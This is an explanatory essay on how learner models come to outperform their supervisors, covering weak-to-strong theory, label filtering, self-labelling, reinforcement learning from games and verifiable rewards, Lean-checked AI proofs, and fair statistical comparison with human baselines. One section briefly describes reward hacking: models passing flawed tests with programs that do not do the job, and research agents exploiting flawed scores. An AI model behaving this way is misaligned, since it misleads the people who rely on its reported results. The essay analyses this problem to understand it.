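A student can outperform its supervisor even when both use the same kind of model and the same training rule. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) used linear models for both, trained with no penalty and no early stopping. The supervisor learned from noisy ground truth, and the student learned from the supervisor's answers to $m$ new questions. When several solutions fit the answers exactly, training uses the one with the smallest weights.

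If the model has $p$ weights, then $p$ or more labels determine all of them, and the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor. With fewer labels, it can recover only part of the supervisor's solution. For example, with 600 labels and 1,000 weights, it recovers 60% on average across all directions. It recovers more in directions where the inputs vary a lot and less where they vary little. If the useful signal lies mainly in the high-variance directions and the supervisor's noise in the low-variance ones, the student loses a larger share of the noise than of the signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses the same share of both and cannot outperform the supervisor.

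The student therefore outperforms the supervisor only within an intermediate range of label counts. It fails to learn the signal if it has too few labels and reproduces the supervisor's errors if it has too many. The lower limit depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. In some cases, when $p$ is very large, a label count equal to any fixed share of $p$ below 100% is enough. In others, the share must exceed a threshold, and the range can also split in two, with one part at a handful of labels and the other at a large share of $p$.

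Zeinalpour and Najafi also analysed a student with more features than its supervisor. They found that the number of labels or the number of features, whichever is smaller, can filter out the errors. When there are fewer features than labels, additional labels do no harm and only make the student's estimate more precise.

Language models have shown the same pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which one model trained another. In that study, adding labels beyond some point pushed the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The falling accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass through the data looks like the same problem.

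Under these explanations, a student can outperform its supervisor without any pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that has learned in pretraining roughly where the relevant feature lies, in a small subspace of $s$ dimensions out of $d$, but not the feature itself. They prove that the student can find the feature from a weak supervisor's outputs on about $s^{3/2}$ examples, however large $d$ is. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 1,000 examples are enough for a subspace of 100 dimensions. The student also keeps its other abilities, provided those tasks have enough neurons of their own.

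### Supervisors that know different things

A supervisor can also know things that its student does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' probabilities and for whether they give the same wrong answer.

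Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, but after controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, still clearly distinguishable from zero. This does not prove that dissimilarity causes the gain, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

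On average, the students scored 75.1% before training, and their supervisors scored 79.2%. The students scored 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, compared with 86.3% after training on ground truth. These averages give a PGR of 46%. The supervisors were "weak" only in size, since fine-tuning had made them better at these tasks than the untrained students.

To find out where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by who could answer them:

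- Where the supervisor was wrong but the ground-truth-trained student was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. This is ability the student already had.
- Where the supervisor was right but the ground-truth-trained student was wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gained from the supervisor.

The second figure, 42.2%, probably overstates what the supervisor taught. Two students trained separately on ground truth would also disagree on some questions, so part of it may be chance variation between training runs. Still, the result suggests that ground-truth training is not the ceiling. A student that correctly answered every question either model got right would score 89.2%.

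This source of improvement may shrink as models get better, because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues also found this pattern across 130 language models.

### Filtering the labels

If a student inherits errors from its labels, removing the wrong labels should help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict which of the supervisor's answers are correct. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations at the final word, not the wording of the answer. These activations may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

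The table gives accuracy in per cent. The student had 14 billion parameters for general knowledge and the first chess row, 13 billion for the second chess row, and 8 billion for mathematics. The supervisors had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
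| Competition mathematics | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles (Qwen3 models) | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles (OLMo2 models) | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that each method recovers, but they measure it from the untrained student instead of the supervisor, so it is not PGR. The difference matters for general knowledge, where the untrained student was already so far ahead of its supervisor that it would have had a PGR of 78%. Most of the trained student's lead was therefore ability it had before training. Filtering the labels added about one point over training on unfiltered labels, which was less than training itself added.

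Students are more likely to have gained new ability in chess. The untrained students solved no puzzles, and after training the Qwen3 student solved more than six times as many as its supervisor. It cannot have done this by copying the supervisor's general level of play. However, the untrained students may have scored zero partly because they did not answer in the required form, so the experiment does not show how much chess the student learned.

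The filter also changed which puzzles the student saw. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct, and the kept puzzles were easier than average. The student trained on ground truth saw a different set of puzzles, which helps explain how the filtered labels beat ground truth. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the kept labels with the official answers, the Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's labels. The choice of puzzles therefore explains most of the result. Their ease alone does not explain it at this size, because a random set of equally easy puzzles led to only 35.9%.

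Training the models in a chain from smallest to largest, with each student supervising the next, raised the final score to 48.2%. Burns and colleagues had also improved chess results with a chain, but here each step used a filter trained on correct answers.

The method's main limitation is that it needs correct answers. These can come from related questions, such as easier mathematics problems, but the filter became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Trust filtering therefore extends a limited supply of ground truth to new questions.

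Other recent work changes what the student learns from the supervisor. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that, as in the copying argument, a student trained to match a weaker model's word probabilities can at best become that model or something derived from it. The paper proposes using the change in the weak model over its own training to scale the student's learning steps, rather than as a target for the student to match.

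*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a gain outside the subject of training. A small model specialised in mathematics supervised a larger student on mathematics only. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, passing the small model's 51.8%. The mathematics training could hardly have taught the science, so the student must have used knowledge from pretraining, though the reasoning skill it applied may have been new. Ordinary copying of the small model also raised the science score, to 54.4%, but made the student slightly worse at following instructions.

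### Training without outside labels

If a student already has the ability, the supervisor's labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models produced themselves. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels $y_i$ for the questions $x_i$ that scores highly on

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}.$$

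The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea the model has learned. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this sum. Labels would also be easy to predict if every question had the same one, so the second term applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be correct.

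The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks a question, assigns the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises and occasionally keeps them if it falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

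Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on ground truth. They scored 77.0% compared with 78.1% at checking mathematics solutions, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. The gap with people was widest at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80%, the same as a model fine-tuned on ground truth.

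Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled in this way. Another of Anthropic's reward models gave it about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

These students showed ability they already had, because the method gives them no information about the task beyond its description and the contradiction rules. This limit showed in one experiment, where Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance because it couldn't infer their rule from its own idea of a good poem, though a few labels from a person would have helped.

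*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. If the pretrained model assigns high joint probability to a set of answers, the set can also be described briefly using that model. Preferring such sets acts as regularization because it favours patterns learned in pretraining over arbitrary ones.

Truth may not be the pattern most familiar to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on data that also contained a competing pattern. They used an algorithm related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution from two, but the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Performance fell,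 and for some methods it also fell when one solution just had extra punctuation. In another test, most methods sorted public statements by political leaning even though the prompt asked for factual accuracy.

The methods also performed poorly when some questions had no definite answer and when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code. Neither training on easy questions with known answers nor combining several methods reliably solved these problems. Canavan and colleagues could detect the failures only because they had ground truth for their test questions.

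## Learning from outcomes the supervisor does not supply

The label-free methods could bring out only knowledge already in the model, because their training added no new information. Results from the world, such as who won a game, do add information, and developers often combine them with supervision. They first train the learner to imitate the supervisor until it succeeds at least some of the time, and then train it on the results of its own attempts.

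### From copied actions to scored results

Imitation and reinforcement learning can train the same network by almost the same rule. In imitation, each update moves the policy in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t^{\text{sup}}\mid s_t),$$

which makes the supervisor's actions more probable. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the direction is

$$\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

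where the actions $a_t$ are the learner's own, $R$ is the return of the episode and $b$ is a typical return. Actions from better-than-usual episodes become more probable, and actions from worse ones less so.

The supervisor's actions do not appear in the second formula, so the copying argument no longer applies. The learner can keep improving from results until no small change to its policy would raise the expected return. By then it may far outperform the supervisor, although it can also get stuck at a poor policy.

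The supervisor still influences where the learner starts, and a learner that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the learner is rewarded only if it gets all of them right. A learner that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. If imitating the supervisor has raised that to 90% per step, the learner succeeds in about 12% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

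### Trying what the supervisor would not do

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, combined a supervisor's policy with scored results in a single algorithm. They studied tasks made up of many small decisions, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence word by word. Their algorithm, LOLS, repeats four steps:

1. Follow the learner's current policy to some point in the task.
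2. Try every action available there.
3. Finish each attempt with the supervisor's policy with probability $\beta$, and otherwise with the learner's own.
4. Score the finished results, and train the learner to prefer the actions that led to the lowest loss.

The first step lets the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes, which a good supervisor would never make. The third step addresses a problem that also arose in maturation. A good first action looks worthless if the supervisor then fails to build on it. Finishing every attempt with the learner's policy would avoid this problem but lose the supervisor's help.

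Let $L$ be the expected loss, so that lower is better, and let $D$ be the total improvement still available from changing the learner's decisions one at a time. Chang and colleagues prove that

$$\beta\,\big[L(\text{learner})-L(\text{supervisor})\big]+(1-\beta)\,D \;<\; \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how imperfectly the learner was trained. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, suppose $D$ is 0.3, so there is still much to improve. The learner's loss must then be at least 0.26 below the supervisor's. If $D$ is zero, the learner may be up to 0.04 worse than its supervisor, but no single change of decision would help it. The guarantee therefore does not promise that the learner will win. It rules out a learner that is no better than its supervisor and still has large, easy improvements to make. Even with unlimited data, $\Delta$ may not shrink to zero.

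The table shows the percentage of words in newspaper sentences that the learner linked to the correct parent word when step 1 used the learner's policy.

| Supervisor's policy | Supervisor finishes | Either finishes ($\beta=0.5$) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good only at obvious choices | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary legal actions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

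With the mixture, replacing an optimal supervisor with an almost useless one lowered the learner's score by only about one point. The scores came from sentences that people had already parsed correctly, so the learner had access to ground truth that the poor supervisors lacked.

Chang and colleagues also show that improving a policy through single changes can be slow. In the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change improves doubles with each extra decision, so a task with 30 decisions could take about a billion updates.

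### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known demonstration was in the board game Go. DeepMind first trained a network for its program AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from wins and losses using the second formula above. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2016 that the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network. DeepMind used the self-play games to train another network to estimate the chance of winning from any position, and combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

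The network trained to imitate human players was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger self-play network, probably because human players consider a more varied set of moves. Learning from wins had made the self-play network better at choosing one move but worse at supplying several good candidates. A later dispute about language models concerns a similar effect.

AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, learned without human games. It started from random play, given only the rules. At each move a search looked ahead, and the network learned to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network had slightly better play to imitate. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89–11 against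 AlphaGo Master, a much stronger successor to that version.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, was beating it within a day of training. Human demonstrations had given AlphaGo a useful start but were not necessary, because the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game. Other Go programs that were superhuman in ordinary play later lost to opponents that used unusual strategies.

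### Whether checked answers teach language models anything new

Some questions given to language models also have answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. RLVR has raised scores considerably, but in 2025 researchers began to dispute whether it adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

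The usual test compares the trained model with the base model, meaning the same model before RLVR, and gives each $k$ attempts at every problem. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt has a probability of

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

of solving it at least once in $k$. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

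Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

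With that many attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took a set of school mathematics problems and read each model's solutions to the hardest ones it had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the result on these problems, and they are even less likely in programming, where code has to pass every test.

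Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is probably near 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on such a problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the model's range of answers. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised the average success rate on a single attempt only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model could therefore gain new abilities even while its average pass@256 falls.

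Chen and colleagues looked for such abilities in two ways. First, they found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. This is weak evidence, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems. Second, and more convincingly, when they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

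Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the chain about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Given 256 attempts, the model has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem at the lower accuracy and is almost certain to solve it at the higher one. Training can therefore make a problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new kind of step.

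The dispute was still open in late 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) maintains that RLVR without external exploration mainly redistributes probability among things the base model could already do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) cites Liu and colleagues' opposing claim that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead even at large $k$. The evidence suggests that standard training mostly improves reliability and somewhat reduces variety, and that training directed at unsolved problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It is less clear how far such training can extend that range in the largest models, since the experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters.

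A learner can outperform its supervisor whether or not training gives it new abilities. A model that once found the right answer in 1% of attempts and now finds it every time may have overtaken the people who wrote its training data. A correct answer among the base model's 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can identify it.

### Proofs that no supervisor had found

Mathematics now has cases where nobody could have demonstrated the answer to the learner. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, a square grid gives about $2n$, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than $n$. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta$ above zero, there are arrangements with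 at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

The proof uses established tools from algebraic number theory, a field few people had expected to be relevant to the question. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Like the long chains of reasoning, the proof combined familiar steps to get a result that had been out of reach.

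In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Larger tables have many more products to add up. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion, but a shortcut gives its determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for an $n$-by-$n$ table must grow at least as fast as $\exp(k(\log n)^{4/3})$ for some positive constant $k$, which exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method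 takes about $2^n$ operations, so the number actually needed remains uncertain.

These results are unusually direct evidence that models can surpass human supervisors, because specialists had tried for decades and failed. They do not show that the models are better than mathematicians on every problem. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The results also do not settle the dispute about base models, because a proof by a trained model does not show how often the same model would have found it before RLVR.

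### What the proof checker contributes

Outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof by following an argument they had not been able to find. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic published the paper and the Lean translation before any mathematician had checked the proof by hand.

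Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The supervisor therefore needs to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one, but doesn't need to find the proof or even understand it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof would pass. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could have been misled.

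Checking the statement can be a lot of work. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Lean has also had a bug in its checking. Even so, Lean's check is much stricter than ordinary reading, and it works no matter how far the prover's ability exceeds the reader's.

The check covers only correctness, so a proof can pass it and still be hard to read. The proof in OpenAI's paper on the unique games conjecture came with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, still found the paper impossible to read without AI help, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*.

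### Where the score runs out

A learner can train on outcomes only if someone can score them. Go and formal proofs have exact rules for success, but a legal strategy or a plan for a city's water supply does not, and its results may arrive years too late to train on. Developers then have to use a substitute, such as a person's approval or a model's prediction of it, and the supervisor's errors affect the score again.

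Even with an automatic score, training rewards a point earned through a flaw in the test as much as one earned as intended. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 20% of attempts, and in another 2% writes one that passes the tests without doing the job. If training removes the failures and keeps the passing programs in proportion, every attempt passes, but only 91% are correct. The other 9% are false solutions, up from 2% before training. On a harder problem, where the model never writes a correct program but still exploits the flaw 2% of the time, the same training makes every attempt a false solution. AI agents doing research have also exploited flawed scores.

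## Ruling out luck and unfair comparisons

A learner may score higher than its supervisor because one of these mechanisms worked, because it had an easier version of the job, or because the test happened to suit it. Few studies compare a learner with the people who trained it, so some of the most careful recent examples compare AI models with outside experts. Both kinds of comparison need the same precautions.

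### The same job under the same conditions

A fair test gives the learner and supervisor the same tasks, time, tools and information. The supervisor also needs an incentive to answer accurately. A contractor paid a flat fee per label earns the most by answering quickly, so those labels may be worse than the ones the same person would give if paid for accuracy.

Published human baselines rarely include enough detail to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models on images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated how long people had to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications those people had and what resources they could use. It also asks developers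 to report any differences between the human and model tests, and to explain any difference in how the two scores summarise performance.

The comparison should also let the supervisor do the job it is good at. If the supervisor mainly judges, a tester could have it pick the best of several attempts by an untrained copy of the learner. If the picked attempts are as good as the trained learner's work, training has saved the supervisor time but hasn't improved on what the two could already do together. Similarly, a learner that averages out its supervisor's scattered mistakes should be compared with the supervisor's most common answer over, say, ten tries, because it may beat a single answer but only equal the most common one.

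A comparison can also be unfair if the two sides were tested at different times. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in 2024. The institute had used statistical extrapolation to compare those scores with the scores of models answering newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound. The extrapolation has to separate better forecasting from easier questions, and it becomes less reliable as the human scores age.

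### An expert baseline with equal budgets

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took unusual care to equalise conditions in *TasteVal*, which measured how well people and models design machine-learning experiments on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carried it out, blind to which of the two had designed it. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments.

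The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no more efficient than the experts. Opus 5.5's lead in final quality was much smaller. Its scores, measured from a deliberately weak solution, were 14% higher than the experts', with an interval from 1% to 31%.

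The comparison favored the experts, because it used the best expert attempt on each problem but the average of each model's six attempts. However, the intervals account for chance in the choice of problems and in the models' attempts, but not in the experts' results. With about three experts per problem, the best attempt from a different group could have been noticeably better or worse, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

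Attempts with equal computing time also differed in cost, averaging $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could do even better if they spent as much as the experts. The cost difference would matter to someone deciding whom to hire, but it might not matter to someone with a fixed supply of processors.

One of their follow-up experiments shows how easily a model and experts can end up being compared under different conditions. On four of the problems, they stopped telling the model how its work would be scored, which is closer to real research. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 does not show that they would have beaten the model at it.

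### Testing the disagreements

Once the conditions are fair, the remaining worry is chance. Since questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap between learner and supervisor, the evidence that one is better lies entirely in the questions that only one of them gets right. If the two are equally good, each of those questions is like a coin toss, as likely to go to one as to the other. The paired sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the learner wins $W$ of these questions and loses $L$, with $W > L$ and $n = W + L$, then

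$$p = \frac{2}{2^n}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The learner from the first section scored 86% against its supervisor's 80%. In a test of 100 questions, it would win 9 of their 12 disagreements and lose 3. Twelve coin tosses can fall in 4,096 ways, and 299 of them contain three losses or fewer. Doubling this to include splits that are equally uneven in the supervisor's favour gives 598 out of 4,096, or a $p$ of about 0.15, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. With 400 questions and the same rates, the learner would win 36 and lose 12, and $p$ would fall below 0.001.

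The table adds the other learner from that section, which also scored 86% but disagreed with its supervisor on 30% of questions.

| Disagreement rate | Questions | Won | Lost | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 12% | 400 | 36 | 12 | 0.0007 |
| 30% | 100 | 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 400 | 72 | 48 | 0.04 |

Both learners lead by six points, but the second needs a longer test because more of its wins and losses cancel out. If $g$ is the true gain and $d$ the share of questions that only one of the two gets right, a test with about an 80% chance of reaching a $p$ below 0.05 needs roughly

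$$\frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

questions. That is about 260 for the first learner and 650 for the second. To detect a gain of one point with 12% disagreement, the test would need about 9,400.

The method works only if the learner and supervisor answer the same questions. If each had answered a different set of 400, scores of 86% and 80% would give a $p$ of about 0.02 instead of 0.0007, because one of them might have been given an easier set. The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about one passage may provide little more evidence than one if a reader who misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong.

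Pairing also helps in games and robot tasks, which produce returns instead of right and wrong answers. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, mostly because some starting positions are harder than others. When learner and supervisor start from the same positions, the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of only 4 points. After 100 paired episodes, the average difference has a standard error of 0.4 points. With separate starting positions, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and it would take more than twelve times as many episodes to match the paired precision.

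### A statistical tie between forecasters and bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a paired comparison of this kind. Professional forecasters and AI bots predict the same future events, so neither side can look up the answers. For each question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \ln \frac{q_{\text{bots}}}{q_{\text{pros}}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 60% and the bots 57%, the bots score −5.1.

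*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a single question, that lead would be equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% when the bots gave it 50%. The $p$-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time.

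A tie like this does not prove that the teams are equally good. The $p$-value implies that the average lead is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so either team could have a modest advantage that the test did not detect. To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, a tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. The summer result is still evidence against a gap as wide as the one in spring 2025, when the professionals led by about 20 points.

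The outcome also depends on which bots take part. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

The choice of statistical test can affect the result as much as the choice of competitors. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring season, when the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of 99 questions. A sign test on that split gives a $p$ of about 0.01, a clear win for the professionals. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the professionals' average lead was only 1.25 points, which chance could easily explain. The sign test counts only which side was closer on each question, while the average score also counts how much closer. Either can be the right measure, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results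 can pick the one that favors a preferred side.

The conditions also differed. In spring the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half and did not see the professionals' forecasts, though they may have had later news.

### How picking the best run creates a gain

The sign test assumes that the tester compared only one learner with the supervisor, but researchers often train several and report the best. Suppose ten training runs are all exactly as good as the supervisor, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run should appear about 4.6 points better than the supervisor. The expected false advantage is 2.5 points with three runs and 7.5 points with 100.

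Reporting only the best of several training runs can make a learner falsely appear to outperform its supervisor. So can reporting only the most favourable of several tests, scoring rules or stopping points. Burns and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they picked the best stopping point for one of their measurements.

Public leaderboards also select among many entrants. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. If all of them were exactly as good as a reference forecast, about 13 would still appear significantly better at the usual 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.0001. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with the market prices they had been given for some of the questions. After a correction for the number of tests, none beat those prices and 442 did worse, although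 they could have matched the prices by repeating them.

### Lucky scores and lucky runs

A learner can get an unusually good result through luck in testing or in training. If the test happened to contain questions that suited the learner, its advantage will disappear on new questions. If training happened to go well, the learner really is better and will keep its advantage on new questions, but training another learner by the same method may not reproduce it.

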